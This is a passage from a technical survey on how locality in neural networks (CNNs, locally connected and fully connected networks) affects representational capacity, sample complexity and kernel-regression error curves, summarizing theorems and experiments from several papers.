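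- If the pairs are 1–2 and 3–4, the cut through the middle separates no pair. Whether the left side is allowed has nothing to do with the right side, so the matrix is a single product and its entanglement is 0. Cutting off a single position separates it from its partner, which gives $\ln 2$, so the network needs width 2.
- If the pairs are 1–3 and 2–4, the middle cut separates both. Each of the four patterns on the left is compatible with exactly one pattern on the right. The matrix is the 4 by 4 identity matrix, with four equal singular values, so the entanglement is $\ln 4$ and the network needs width 4.

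If each position in the left half of $N$ positions is paired with one in the right half, the entanglement is $(N/2)\ln 2$ and the required width is $2^{N/2}$, or about 4.3 billion for 64 positions. If adjacent positions are paired instead (1–2, 3–4 and so on), the amount of dependence is the same, but width 2 is enough for any $N$.

### What the entanglement theorem proves

By the general theorem, a tree of width $R$ can fit the table only if the entanglement is low. If the tree reproduces the table exactly, the entanglement at every canonical partition is at most $\ln R$, because each matrix has at most $R$ non-zero singular values. If the tree reproduces the table only approximately, the limit is higher by terms that vanish as the error goes to zero but grow with the number of positions.

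In the other direction, let $\epsilon$ be the error as a fraction of the table's overall size. A tree of width $R$ can achieve this error if, at every canonical partition,

$$S \le \frac{\epsilon^2 \ln R}{2N-3}.$$

This condition comes from keeping the $R$ largest singular values at each partition and dropping the rest. Each dropped share $\rho_i$ is at most $1/R$, so it contributes at least $\rho_i \ln R$ to the entropy $S$. The dropped shares therefore sum to at most $S/\ln R$. A tree with $N$ positions has $2N-3$ distinct canonical partitions, and in the worst case their squared errors add up.

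There is a large gap between the necessary condition and the sufficient one. Consider a network of width 64 and data with 1,024 two-valued positions. An exact fit is impossible if the entanglement is above $\ln 64$, or about 4.2. Allowing an error of 10% raises this limit to about 7.7, because 1% of the sum of the squared singular values can then be spread over a vast number of small ones. The sufficient condition guarantees the same accuracy only if the entanglement is below 0.00002. Between 0.00002 and 7.7, a factor of nearly 400,000, neither condition determines whether the network can fit the data. The paper's title describes the condition as necessary and sufficient, which is true only in the loose sense that low entanglement is necessary and much lower entanglement is sufficient.

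Part of the gap comes from adding up the errors of all the partitions, which is often too pessimistic. The rest comes from summarizing the singular values with one number, the entanglement. Suppose one singular value accounts for 98% of the sum of squares, and $2^{50}$ equal ones share the remaining 2%. The entanglement is only about 0.79, less than $\ln 3$. Yet to keep the error within 10%, the network can drop at most 1% of the sum of squares, so it must keep half of the small values, which requires a width of about $2^{49}$.

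To apply the theorem to two-class classification, Alexander and colleagues construct a table from the data, which they call the data tensor, $\mathcal{D}$. When each position takes one of two values, the entry for a pattern is the probability of seeing it with the label $+1$ minus the probability of seeing it with the label $-1$. If $\mathcal{W}$ is the network's table of scores, the average of label times score is the sum of the products of corresponding entries in $\mathcal{W}$ and $\mathcal{D}$. Among all tables of a fixed size (the square root of the sum of squared entries), the average is largest when $\mathcal{W}$ is proportional to $\mathcal{D}$. A local network does well by this criterion if it can approximate $\mathcal{D}$, so the two conditions on entanglement become conditions on the data.

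A network can fail this criterion and still classify every input correctly. Suppose the right half of every input is a copy of the left half, and the label depends only on the first position. The entries of $\mathcal{D}$ are then non-zero only where the halves agree, and the entanglement at the middle is the maximum, $(N/2)\ln 2$. By the theorem, no narrow tree can approximate $\mathcal{D}$. But a tree of width 1 classifies every input correctly, since it only has to pass the value of the first position to the top. Its table is not proportional to $\mathcal{D}$ because it also assigns scores to inputs that never occur.

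The data tensor thus mixes the dependence among the inputs with the dependence of the label on the inputs, which the conventional account needs to keep separate. High entanglement can come from either. In this example, the target is as local as possible, and all of the entanglement comes from the inputs. Low entanglement is therefore not strictly necessary for classification accuracy.

### Swapping and rearranging the inputs

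Alexander and colleagues tested the link between entanglement and accuracy on Speech Commands, a dataset of short recordings of single spoken words. They swapped randomly chosen positions, the same ones in every recording, and gradually increased the number of swaps. As the number grew, entanglement under the canonical partitions rose and accuracy fell for three kinds of local network: a CNN, a network with local attention, and S4, a recurrent network designed for very long sequences.

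The entanglement measured in such curves cannot exceed $\ln m$, because a data tensor estimated from $m$ examples is a sum of $m$ simple products. For 10,000 examples, the limit is 9.2, so very high entanglement in the underlying distribution may not show up in a finite sample. The sum also keeps the calculation manageable, since one can compute the entanglement from comparisons between examples without writing out the full tensor.

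If a bad order raises entanglement, a better order should lower it, and Alexander and colleagues turned this into a method for rearranging inputs before training. Trying every order is out of the question, and so is calculating the entanglement for each. The method uses correlations between pairs of positions as a substitute:

1. Draw a graph with a node for every position, and give the link between two nodes a weight that reflects how strongly the positions are correlated.
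2. Split the nodes into two equal groups so that the total weight of the links between the groups is as small as possible.
3. Put one group in the left half of the new order and the other in the right half.
4. Repeat the procedure within each half until only single positions remain.

Computer scientists call step 2 the minimum balanced cut problem. Solving it exactly is intractable for large graphs, but programs exist that find good approximate solutions. In the example with pairs 1–3 and 2–4, the best cut separates {1, 3} from {2, 4}, because no correlation crosses it. The new order is 1, 3, 2, 4, and the required width falls from 4 to 2.

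On Speech Commands, Alexander and colleagues compared the original recordings, the same recordings in random order, and the random order after rearrangement. The accuracies were as follows, in per cent:

| Network | Original order | Random order | Rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 59.8 | 5.5 | 18 |
| S4 | 69.6 | 9.4 | 30.1 |
| Local attention | 48.1 | 7.8 | 12.9 |

Rearrangement roughly tripled the accuracy of the CNN and S4, but it recovered only about a third of the accuracy S4 had lost, a quarter for the CNN and an eighth for local attention. Guessing among some three dozen words would score around 3%.

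There are at least two plausible reasons for the incomplete recovery. The method uses only pairwise correlations, so its cuts may have been far from the best possible. Weight sharing may also have limited the recovery, because all three networks use the same weights at every position, unlike the tree in the theorem. Rearrangement puts related samples near each other again, but a sample that used to come just before another may now come three places after it, and the arrangement differs from one part of the recording to the next. Separate weights could fit these differences, but a shared filter cannot. Training an LCN on the same three versions would show how much of the loss is due to locality alone.

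The method also ignores the labels. It groups correlated inputs and relies on the label depending on those same groups. The inputs in the task that Lahoti and colleagues describe are uncorrelated random noise, so the method could not restore their positions if someone scrambled them.

The order of columns in a table is usually arbitrary, so rearranging them might make local networks useful for data they are not normally considered for. Alexander and colleagues tried this on three tabular datasets, *dna*, *semeion* and *isolet*, and the local networks became more accurate than with randomly ordered columns. However, these datasets come from stretches of DNA, scanned digits and recordings of spoken letters, which all have a natural order. A table of customers' ages, incomes and purchases would be a harder test. Alexander and colleagues also include a comparison with XGBoost, the kind of method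 local networks would have to compete with on tables. XGBoost combines many small decision trees and is unaffected by column order.

### Networks that do more than multiply

The theorem applies to networks whose nodes multiply, but most CNNs use ReLU units, and results of this kind do not carry over automatically. *Analysis and Design of Convolutional Networks via Hierarchical Tensor Decompositions* (2017) reports that a shallow multiplying network would need exponential size to compute almost every function that a deep one computes. The corresponding result for ReLU networks is "incomplete", because shallow networks can compute a non-negligible share of the deep networks' functions without exponential size.

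The difference also affects the necessary condition on entanglement. Take the hardest case above, in which each position in the left half must match one in the right half, and the multiplying tree needs width $2^{N/2}$. A tree of ReLU units can read the left half as a binary number $u$ and the right half as a binary number $v$. Each node only has to add a multiple of one incoming number to the other, so width 1 is enough below the top. The top then computes

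$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(u-v) - \mathrm{ReLU}(v-u)\big),$$

which is 1 if the halves match and 0 if they don't. For 32 positions, $u$ and $v$ stay below 65,536, so a computer can store them exactly. The multiplying tree would need a width of 65,536 for the same table.

This solution is fragile, because a small error in $u$ or $v$ changes the answer, and there is little reason to expect gradient descent to find it. But the theorem is about what networks can represent, and high entanglement does not prevent a narrow ReLU network from representing the data. Any practical obstacle must come from limited precision or from training.

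Physicists have studied similar limits because they use neural networks to describe quantum states. *Bound on entanglement in neural quantum states* (2025) proves that, under certain smoothness assumptions, a network with $n$ inputs and $k$ nonlinear units can produce an entanglement of at most order $k \log n$. The matching construction has far more entanglement than that with only three nonlinear steps, so it must violate these assumptions. It relies on the sharp corner of the ReLU. The bound does not depend on how the units are wired, and it constrains only networks with very few nonlinear units. With as many nonlinear units as inputs, which is few by current standards, the bound is higher than the greatest entanglement that $n$ two-valued inputs can have.

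### Images have longer boundaries than sequences

In a sequence, a block has only two ends. If dependence extends only a few positions, only the inputs near those ends contribute to the entanglement, so it stays bounded however long the block is. A moderate width then satisfies the necessary condition for sequences of any length.

The edge of an image block grows with the block's size. Suppose that in an image 32 pixels wide, each pixel in the row just above the middle always equals the pixel directly below it. No dependence in this image spans more than one pixel, but a cut between the top and bottom halves separates 32 pairs. This gives an entanglement of $32 \ln 2$, so the multiplying tree needs a width of $2^{32}$. The boundary law that Lu and colleagues found for the mutual information in MNIST suggests the same difficulty. If entanglement grows in proportion to the side length of a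 block, the required width grows exponentially with that side length. Low entanglement in the theorem's sense is therefore a much stricter condition than local dependence.

*When can classical neural networks represent quantum states?* (2024) assumes a condition that fits images better, and that Hu and colleagues measured in noisy images of digits and clothing. Once the values in a ring around a region are known, the values beyond the ring add almost no information about the region. Under this condition, the probability of a whole pattern is close to a combination of factors that each involve a small neighbourhood. A network can compute these factors separately and then combine them, so no single node has to carry all the information about half an image.

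The theorem concerns the magnitudes of a quantum state's amplitudes, and their squares are ordinary probabilities. For $n$ positions arranged in $D$ dimensions, a network with a depth of order $\log\log n$ is enough, and its width is at most

$$n^{O(\log^{D-1} n)}.$$

For a sequence ($D = 1$), the width is a fixed power of $n$. For an image ($D = 2$), it grows faster than any fixed power but far more slowly than an exponential. These widths are upper limits, so smaller networks may also work. The network outputs the probability of an input, not a label for it, so the result is more relevant to networks that generate data than to classifiers.

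The same work gives a version for recurrent networks, in which a memory of order $\log n$ is enough for a sequence. Natural text probably does not meet the condition, since Chen and colleagues' result implies that it needs a memory that grows as a power of the passage length. Alexander and colleagues did not test text, although much of the importance of recurrent networks and local attention, two of the three families their theorem is meant to explain, comes from their use on text.

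## Theorems on sample size: how many examples locality saves

The fourth premise of the conventional account is that a network with local connections needs fewer training examples than an FCN. Proving this requires an upper bound showing that some number of examples is enough for the local network, and a lower bound showing that an FCN needs more than that number on the same task.

Du, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *How Many Samples are Needed to Estimate a Convolutional Neural Network?*, made an early attempt to calculate how many examples it takes to learn a convolutional filter. They also proved a lower bound for linear classifiers. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, object that the two results concern different classes of tasks, so together they don't show that any one task is easier for a CNN.

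The lower bound is hard to prove because an FCN can represent any CNN. A training algorithm that kept the FCN equivalent to a CNN would need the same number of examples as the CNN, so no theorem can show that FCNs need more examples under every training algorithm. A proof has to use some property of the algorithms people run, and analyzing a whole training run is usually too difficult. Li and colleagues avoided that analysis by using a symmetry that holds at every step of training.

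### The symmetry argument

A rotation, in this section, is any linear transformation $U$ of the inputs that preserves lengths and angles. Reflections count, and so does shuffling the inputs. Lahoti and colleagues explain the argument by comparing two training runs:

1. The first run trains an FCN on inputs $x$. Its first layer multiplies each input by a matrix of weights $A$.
2. The second run uses the same examples and labels, but with every input rotated to $Ux$. Its first layer starts at $AU^\top$, where $U^\top$ is the reverse rotation. All its later layers start with the same weights as in the first run.
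3. The two rotations cancel: $(AU^\top)(Ux) = Ax$. The second layers of both networks therefore receive the same numbers, and the networks make the same errors.
4. If gradient descent changes the first matrix from $A$ to $A - \eta G$, it changes the second to $(A - \eta G)U^\top$. The two matrices still differ only by the rotation, so step 3 applies again, and this continues until training ends.
5. If the starting weights are independent Gaussian random numbers, $AU^\top$ is exactly as likely a starting point as $A$. The second run is therefore a typical run on the rotated data.

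So, on average, an FCN trained this way is exactly as accurate on the rotated task as on the original. The argument holds for FCNs of any depth and width, since only the first layer matters, and also for networks with a fully connected first layer followed by convolutions. It fails at step 2 for a CNN or an LCN, because $AU^\top$ generally connects each unit to inputs from all over the image.

An example from Li and colleagues shows how this symmetry increases the number of examples needed. Each input has $d$ positions, all zero except one, which contains $+1$ or $-1$. The label is the sign of that number. If an algorithm treats all rotations alike, its prediction for a new input can depend only on the training labels and on the angles between the inputs. After fewer than $d/2$ examples, at least half of new inputs have their non-zero number in a position that was always zero during training.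 Such an input is at right angles to every training input, so the prediction is the same for $+1$ and $-1$. The algorithm therefore gets at least a quarter of all answers wrong. A CNN that multiplies every position by the same positive weight and adds up the results would get all of them right.

The general argument works by counting tasks. If $n$ examples are enough for the original task, they are enough for every rotated version of it, and the algorithm can only tell the versions apart from the examples. Suppose the inputs look the same in every version, so that only the labels carry information. There are at most $2^n$ ways to label $n$ inputs with two classes, so an algorithm that can learn any of $N$ clearly different versions needs at least roughly $\log_2 N$ examples. Specifying a rotation takes 1 angle in a plane, 3 in ordinary space and $d(d-1)/2$ in $d$ dimensions. The number of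 distinguishable versions can therefore grow exponentially with $d^2$, and the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to $d^2$.

### Comparing two halves of the input

Li and colleagues applied this to inputs of $2d$ independent Gaussian random numbers. The label is $+1$ if the first half of the input has the larger sum of squares, and $-1$ if the second half does.

The Gaussian distribution is the same in every direction, so a learner cannot infer anything about the rotation from unlabelled inputs. An FCN trained by gradient descent needs on the order of $d^2$ examples to get below a certain fixed error rate, while a CNN can reach any chosen accuracy with a number of examples that does not depend on $d$.

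An earlier argument by Ng (2004) used the same symmetry but gave a gap of order $d$. It also did not rule out that each training algorithm has a different hard task, in which case changing an FCN's learning rate or weight penalty could remove the difficulty. Li and colleagues give a single task that is hard for all rotation-symmetric algorithms.

The CNN in this theorem is unusual, however, because its filter size is 1, so each unit takes a single number as input. The network squares the numbers, adds up the squares within each half, and combines the two sums using two weights and a constant. Shuffling the positions within each half would not change its output. Its advantage comes from weight sharing and the built-in division into halves, and does not depend on which inputs are neighbours.

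Li and colleagues also tested the gap with more ordinary networks. They labelled 32 by 32 colour images by whether the first colour channel had a larger sum of squares than the second. CNNs with 3 by 3 patches consistently beat FCNs on both random noise and CIFAR-10 photographs.

### What Adam changes

The $d^2$ bound covers gradient descent, with or without momentum, and training with the usual penalty on the sum of squared weights. It does not cover Adam or AdaGrad, which adjust the step size separately for each weight. Under these optimisers, an FCN keeps its symmetry under shuffling of the inputs, because each weight's adjustment moves with the weight, but loses its symmetry under general rotations, because they mix weights together.

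Li and colleagues prove a smaller gap for this case, using a task that does depend on neighbours. The input is a ring of $d$ black pixels with two white ones, and the network has to tell whether the white pixels are adjacent or separated by one black pixel.

Suppose a test image has white pixels at positions 10 and 11, and no training image has a white pixel at 11 or 12. Swapping positions 11 and 12 leaves every training image unchanged but moves the test image's white pixels to 10 and 12, which gives it the opposite label. A shuffle-symmetric algorithm must give any particular label with the same probability to both images, so on average it gets one of the two wrong. With fewer than $d/10$ training images, at most a fifth of the pixels are ever white during training, and most test images have such a swap.

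For a ring of 1,000 pixels, an FCN thus needs at least 100 examples to get its average error down to 25%. With nine examples, a CNN has a 99% chance of learning the task perfectly, because one image of each kind is enough. This task differs from the comparison of halves, so the drop from $d^2$ to $d/10$ does not measure how much Adam helps. The theorem does not cover LCNs, which would probably need many examples too, since they have to learn the distinction separately at each position.

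### Patterns of consecutive bits

*Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2020) comes closer to isolating locality, but its theorem concerns computing time rather than the number of examples. The input is a string of $n$ bits, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the label depends only on $k$ consecutive bits, called a $k$-pattern. The learner is not given the pattern's position or the rule that maps it to the label.

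A CNN with one hidden layer and filter size $k$ can learn this by gradient descent. A patch of $k$ bits has $2^k$ possible contents. With enough randomly weighted filters, there is at least one for each possible content that responds only to that content. Gradient descent can then easily find output weights that select the right position and give each content its label. The number of filters needed grows with $2^k$, so the method stays practical as long as $k$ is at most about $\log_2 n$.

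The proof does not rely on the filters being the same at every position. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conclude that LCNs are "as good as" CNNs on this problem, so local wiring is enough here without weight sharing.

The result for FCNs concerns the $k$-pattern whose label is the product of the $k$ bits. For random bits, products over different sets of positions are uncorrelated. The gradient for any one weight depends on how strongly the label correlates with a quantity that the network computes, and the squared correlations of that quantity with all possible products have a bounded sum. The random starting weights are drawn the same way for every position, so each set of $k$ positions gets the same share of this sum on average. For $n = 1{,}000$ and $k = 10$, there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ such sets, of which only 991 are consecutive, so the average share is tiny. Unless the network is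 enormous, the gradient is therefore too small to get training started.

More examples would not help, because the calculation already uses the exact average over all possible inputs. The number of examples is not the main obstacle. A search through every set of ten positions would need only about 80 examples, since each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong products. Knowing that the positions are consecutive reduces this to about 10. Locality cuts the number of examples by only a factor of eight, but it cuts the number of sets to search from $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ to 991.

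The theorem bounds only the gradient at the start of training. Lahoti and colleagues note that it gives no lower bound on the number of examples and that its conclusion relies on the computer having finite precision.

Scrambling the bits would remove the CNN's advantage, and Malach and Shalev-Shwartz argue that an automatic search for a better architecture could not restore it. The search would have to find $k$ relevant bits in arbitrary positions among $n$, and nobody knew how to do this in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of $n$) when $k$ is about $\log n$.

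In an experiment, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz placed $n$ handwritten digits in a row and labelled each row by the parity of the middle three digits. The CNN and the LCN, whose patches were wide enough for three digits, did well at every row length tested. The FCN got much worse as the row grew and was no better than chance at 19 digits. The LCN was clearly better than the CNN, perhaps because the relevant digits were always in the same place, so weight sharing didn't help.

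### Separating locality from weight sharing

Wang and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Inductive Biases in Deep Convolutional Networks*, compare all three kinds of network on a single task. It is the one described earlier in which the inputs are independent noise and the target is a product of two sums over adjacent pairs:

$$\frac{1}{d}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d} (x_{2i-1}^2 - x_{2i}^2)\Big)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d} (x_{2d+2i-1}^2 - x_{2d+2i}^2)\Big).$$

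The networks have to predict the value of this expression, cut off at a fixed maximum size, from $4d$ inputs. In the deep CNN and LCN, each layer merges neighbouring positions in pairs, so it takes $\log_2(4d)$ layers to cover the whole input.

The FCN has the full rotation symmetry, so it needs on the order of $d^2$ examples. The LCN has a much smaller symmetry. Swapping the two inputs of a single pair changes the sign of that pair's contribution, but an LCN can compensate by exchanging two weights in each unit that reads the pair. Those units don't share weights with units that read other pairs, and both arrangements are equally likely at the start, so an LCN does equally well on all $2^{2d}$ tasks that result from swapping some pairs and not others. It has to learn from the data which input of each pair counts as positive, and this takes on the order of $d$ examples. A CNN applies the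 same weights to every pair, so it cannot compensate for a swap in just one pair and only has to learn the rule once.

Ignoring constants and smaller factors, the CNN needs at most $\log^2 d$ examples, the LCN about $d$ and the FCN at least $d^2$. For 4,096 inputs ($d = 1{,}024$) and logarithms to base 2, these expressions equal 100, about 1,000 and about a million. Locality alone reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about $d$, and weight sharing reduces it by a further factor of nearly $d$.

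The lower bound for the LCN holds for plain gradient descent and Adam, but the one for the FCN holds only for gradient descent. Both bounds are proportional to the variance of the random noise in the training labels, so they fall to zero if the labels are exact. The upper bounds, for the CNN and the LCN, apply to whichever network minimizes the training error plus a penalty on large weights. Wang and Wu do not prove that gradient descent would find that network.

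Another of their theorems shows that a deep CNN can also learn some nonlocal targets from about $\log^2 d$ examples. The target must depend smoothly on only a few inputs, but those inputs can lie at opposite ends. To pick out one input, each layer keeps either the left or the right member of every pair, so three layers can select any one of eight inputs. Weight sharing makes the choice the same for every pair in a layer, so the network has very little to learn.

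Wang and Wu tested this with 4,096 inputs and 400 examples. A six-layer CNN trained with Adam, without a weight penalty, learned both short-range and long-range targets. A small FCN and a linear regression fitted the training examples but failed on new ones. Depth and weight sharing may therefore give a CNN an advantage even when no small patch is informative, as in the earlier task with two opposite corners of an image.

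### A signal in one of many patches

Lahoti and colleagues criticize the tasks used by Li and colleagues and by Wang and Wu for being unlike vision. Both are hard for the FCN because of the interaction between two halves of the input. This is easiest to see in the comparison of halves. Since $x^2 - y^2 = (x+y)(x-y)$, a rotation turns the difference of two sums of squares into a sum of products, each with one factor from each half of the rotated input. The FCN has to learn which direction in one half is paired with which direction in the other, and this is where the $d^2$ comes from. Recognizing a cat in a photograph is more like finding one informative region in an uninformative background.

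Their own task is closer to this. The input consists of $k$ patches of $d$ numbers each. One patch, chosen at random, contains a fixed pattern $w^*$ or its negative, and the label indicates which. Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ is added to the whole input. Neither the pattern nor its position is known in advance.

All three networks have one hidden layer of $k$ units and output the sum of the units' values. In the LCN and the CNN, each unit reads one patch. The units ignore weak responses: their output is zero unless the weighted sum of their inputs exceeds a threshold in size. Without the noise variance and logarithmic factors, the bounds are:

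| Network | What it has to learn | Number of examples | For $k = 100$, $d = 27$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | $k$ patterns of $kd$ numbers each | At least $k^2d$ | 270,000 |
| LCN | $k$ patterns of $d$ numbers each | At least $kd$, at most $k(k+d)$ | 2,700 to 12,700 |
| CNN | One pattern of $d$ numbers | At most $k+d$ | 127 |

The factor $d$ arises because the pattern to be learned consists of $d$ numbers. The LCN has to learn the pattern separately in each patch. Only one example in $k$ has the pattern in any given patch, so if each unit needs about $d$ useful examples, the network needs about $kd$ examples in total.

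The FCN's sample size has a second factor of $k$ because its architecture does not specify where the patches are. Under the rotation symmetry, the pattern in each of its $k$ positions could point in almost any direction in the $kd$-dimensional input space. Learning one such direction takes about $kd$ examples instead of $d$, and again only one example in $k$ contains it, so the FCN needs about $k^2d$ examples.

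The CNN avoids both increases in sample size because its wiring marks the patches and every example helps to train the same weights, whichever patch contains the pattern. The figure of $k + d$ is still larger than the roughly $d$ examples one might expect it to need. Lahoti and colleagues attribute the extra $k$ to their analysis of gradient descent, though they suggest that using an efficient algorithm may really require those examples. The same term explains the gap between the two bounds for the LCN.

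Unlike Wang and Wu, Lahoti and colleagues prove their upper bounds for a form of gradient descent, which takes only two steps. After the first step, each unit's weights point slightly towards the pattern. That is enough for the threshold to block the patches that contain only noise, so the second step can learn from the informative patches alone. The thresholds are set by a formula that uses $k$ and $d$, rather than learned.

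The numbers in the last column of the table are only orders of magnitude. The theorems require large $k$ and $d$, and the FCN's lower bound and the LCN's upper bound also assume a noise variance of at most about $1/k$. With a variance of $1/100$, the FCN's 270,000 falls to 2,700. The LCN's guarantee also requires at least $80k\ln(kd)$ examples, which is about 63,000 here. The theorems therefore prove a gap between the FCN and the LCN only for patches much larger than these.

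### From artificial tasks to photographs

These results support a limited form of the fourth premise. On some tasks, a local network provably needs fewer examples than an FCN trained by ordinary gradient descent, by a factor that grows with input size. Wang and Wu, and Lahoti and colleagues, also show that part of the saving comes from locality alone. The theorems compare only orders of growth, though. To predict the error for a given number of examples, theorists need simpler models in which they can calculate it exactly.

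None of the bounds applies directly to photographs. In most of these tasks the background is pure noise, so it gives no information about which inputs belong together. Photographs do contain this information, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. Alexander and colleagues used such correlations to partly restore the order of scrambled recordings. Their method works equally well however the inputs are shuffled, so it has the same symmetry as an FCN, yet it can use a local network. This symmetry alone therefore does not prove that learning from photographs takes many more examples without built-in locality. It remains open whether gradient descent on an FCN exploits these correlations.

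The architectures also fit the tasks unusually well. In Lahoti and colleagues' model, the pattern always fills exactly one patch. Wang and Wu's first layer reads exactly the pairs that appear in the target. These networks need fewer examples because their wiring groups the same inputs as the target does. If the relevant inputs were scattered, a network with matching scattered connections would have the same advantage, and a local one would lose it. Another limitation is that Lahoti and colleagues and Malach and Shalev-Shwartz analyse networks with a single hidden layer, which cannot build large features out of small ones.

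These comparisons assume the second premise, that the answers people want are mostly local targets. Lahoti and colleagues define their model so that the pattern that determines the label lies within one patch, and no proof about that model can show that real labels depend on images in the same way. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's experiment with rows of digits shows how much the results depend on this premise. When they changed the label to the parity of the first, middle and last digits, the FCN did much better than the CNN and the LCN on short rows, and all three did poorly on long ones.

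## Solvable models of training: how locality changes the error curve

The bounds on sample size apply to a fixed target error. An error curve plots error against the number of training examples, so it also shows how much a larger training set would help. Nobody can calculate this curve for ordinary networks, because all the weights change together during training. Theorists have instead studied simplified, solvable models, which give very different estimates of how much locality helps.

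### Kernel regression and very wide networks

Kernel regression makes a prediction for a new input by comparing it with every training input. A fixed function $K(x,y)$, the kernel, scores how similar two inputs are. With $n$ training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the prediction is

$$f(x) = \sum_{\mu=1}^{n} c_\mu K(x, x_\mu).$$

Training sets only the numbers $c_\mu$ so that $f$ fits the training labels. This is a linear problem, so the error is much easier to analyse than a network's.

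The results also apply to very wide networks. The more units a layer has, the less each weight needs to change to fit the data. In the limit of infinite width, the changes are so small that the output depends on them linearly. Gradient descent on the squared error then amounts to kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel. Under this kernel, two inputs are similar if the same small changes in the weights affect both outputs alike. Researchers call this training "lazy" because the units keep detecting the random features they started with.

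The network's wiring determines its kernel. Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021), in *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*, work this out for networks with one hidden layer. Let $x_i$ be the $i$-th of $p$ patches, and let $K_{\mathrm{FC}}$ be the kernel of an FCN that reads a single patch. Then

$$K_{\mathrm{LCN}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i} K_{\mathrm{FC}}(x_i,y_i), \qquad K_{\mathrm{CNN}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{p^2}\sum_{i,j} K_{\mathrm{FC}}(x_i,y_j).$$

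The kernel of a locally connected network (LCN) compares each patch of one input only with the patch in the same place in the other input. The kernel of a convolutional network (CNN) compares every patch of one input with every patch of the other, so two inputs can be similar because they contain the same pattern in different places. A fully connected network (FCN) has one patch that covers the whole input.

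### Filter size and the exponent

Favero and colleagues use these kernels in a teacher-student model. The teacher applies a random function $g$ to every patch of $t$ neighbouring inputs and adds up the results. A number $\alpha_t$ describes how smooth $g$ is: if $\alpha_t$ is greater than $2j$, $g$ has at least $j$ derivatives. The student is kernel regression with filter size $s$, which can differ from $t$. Its mean squared error on new inputs falls as

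$$\text{error} \sim n^{-\beta}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\alpha_t}{s}.$$

This holds if $s \ge t$, so that each of the teacher's patches fits inside one of the student's, and if the teacher is not too much smoother than the student's kernel assumes. The total number of inputs does not appear in the exponent. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Any reasonable function of a patch is a sum of waves. Kernel regression learns slowly varying waves first, and with $n$ examples it learns roughly the first $n$ of them.
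2. A wave over $s$ inputs has $s$ frequencies, one for each input. About $k^s$ waves have frequencies up to $k$, so $n$ examples are enough to reach frequencies of about $n^{1/s}$.
3. The remaining error comes from the part of the teacher's function at higher frequencies. Beyond frequency $k$, that part is proportional to $k^{-\alpha_t}$.
4. Setting $k = n^{1/s}$ gives an error proportional to $n^{-\alpha_t/s}$.

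Suppose the teacher is a very wide ReLU network with random weights, so that $\alpha_t = 3$, and its patches contain at most three inputs. A student with $s = 3$ has $\beta = 1$, so reducing the error to a tenth takes ten times as many examples. With $s = 27$, the number of values in a 3 by 3 colour patch, $\beta$ is 1/9, and the same improvement takes a billion times as many examples. An FCN that reads all 3,072 values of a small colour image would need $10^{1024}$ times as many. The number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that a learner combines freely, which is known as the curse of dimensionality. Favero and colleagues cite measured exponents of 0.3 to 0.5 for good networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so real images or networks must have some property that avoids the curse.

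Weight sharing leaves the exponent unchanged. If the teacher uses the same function everywhere, an LCN student needs $p$ times as many examples as a CNN student to reach the same error, because it has to learn the function separately in all $p$ places. With 900 patches, it needs 900 times as many at every error level. A smaller filter, by contrast, reduces the data needed by a factor that grows as the target error falls. Reducing the error to a hundredth takes 100 times the data with $s = 3$ and $10^{18}$ times with $s = 27$. Favero and colleagues conclude that locality, not weight sharing, overcomes the curse of dimensionality.

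But a restriction that doesn't match the target can stop the student from learning it, however many examples there are. If the student's filter is smaller than the teacher's ($s < t$), the student cannot represent the target and its error levels off. A CNN student's error also levels off if the teacher applies a different function at each position, even if the filter size is right.

The exponent depends on the student's filter size, not the teacher's. A student that reads 27 inputs at a time learns as slowly as if all 27 mattered, even if only three do, because a kernel is fixed before training and cannot adapt to the relevant inputs. Networks outside the lazy regime can adapt, so the figure of a billion may greatly overstate the effect of an oversized filter in practice.

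The derivation is not fully rigorous because it relies on the replica method, a technique from statistical physics. Favero and colleagues also derive a more cautious version, which adds a penalty on complicated solutions that weakens as the data grow, and which relies on one unproved assumption. For $s = 3$ and a ReLU student, this version gives an exponent below 3/8, while the original formula gives 1. The exponent still depends on $s$ and not on the size of the input. In simulations with 128 to 8,192 examples, the original formula matched the error curves closely. Favero and colleagues also trained local kernels to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart, and the error fell faster with smaller filters.

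The simulated inputs were mostly independent random numbers, so the target dep 
ends on local patches even though neighboring inputs mostly don't depend on each other. As in the theorems on sample size, patches of scattered inputs would work just as well if the student's connections matched the teacher's.

### Deep kernels and distant inputs

A student with one hidden layer can only add up functions of separate patches. Cagnetta, Favero and Wyart (2022), in *What Can Be Learnt With Wide Convolutional Neural Networks?*, extend the calculation to infinitely wide CNNs of any depth, with patches that do not overlap. These networks can approximate any continuous function of the whole input, but some functions need far fewer examples to learn than others. The exponent of the error curve depends on the smallest receptive field that contains every input the target uses.

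Here the distance between the inputs that the target uses does matter. For a deep CNN that merges 1,024 inputs two at a time, and a target as smooth as the output of a random network of this kind, the exponent is about 1 if the target uses only the first four inputs. If it uses the first two and the last two instead, the exponent drops to 3/512, as low as if it used all 1,024, because the smallest receptive field that contains those four inputs is the whole input. Reducing the error to a tenth would then take more than $10^{170}$ times as many examples. Distance here is measured in the network's tree, so two neighbouring inputs on either side of the midpoint count as far apart.

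This seems to conflict with Wang and Wu's experiment, in which a deep CNN learned a long-range target from 400 examples. But the weights of that network could move far from their starting values. So although these kernels need an enormous number of examples to learn long-range targets, deep CNNs as people train them may not.

When the target is the output of an infinitely wide deep CNN with random weights, no learning method can achieve an exponent above 3/512 in the example with 1,024 inputs. Such targets are impractical to learn, even though they are hierarchical and local at every layer and a network with the same wiring can represent them. Cagnetta and colleagues conclude that they are poor models of real tasks, which people do learn from realistic amounts of data.

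### A hierarchy that networks can learn

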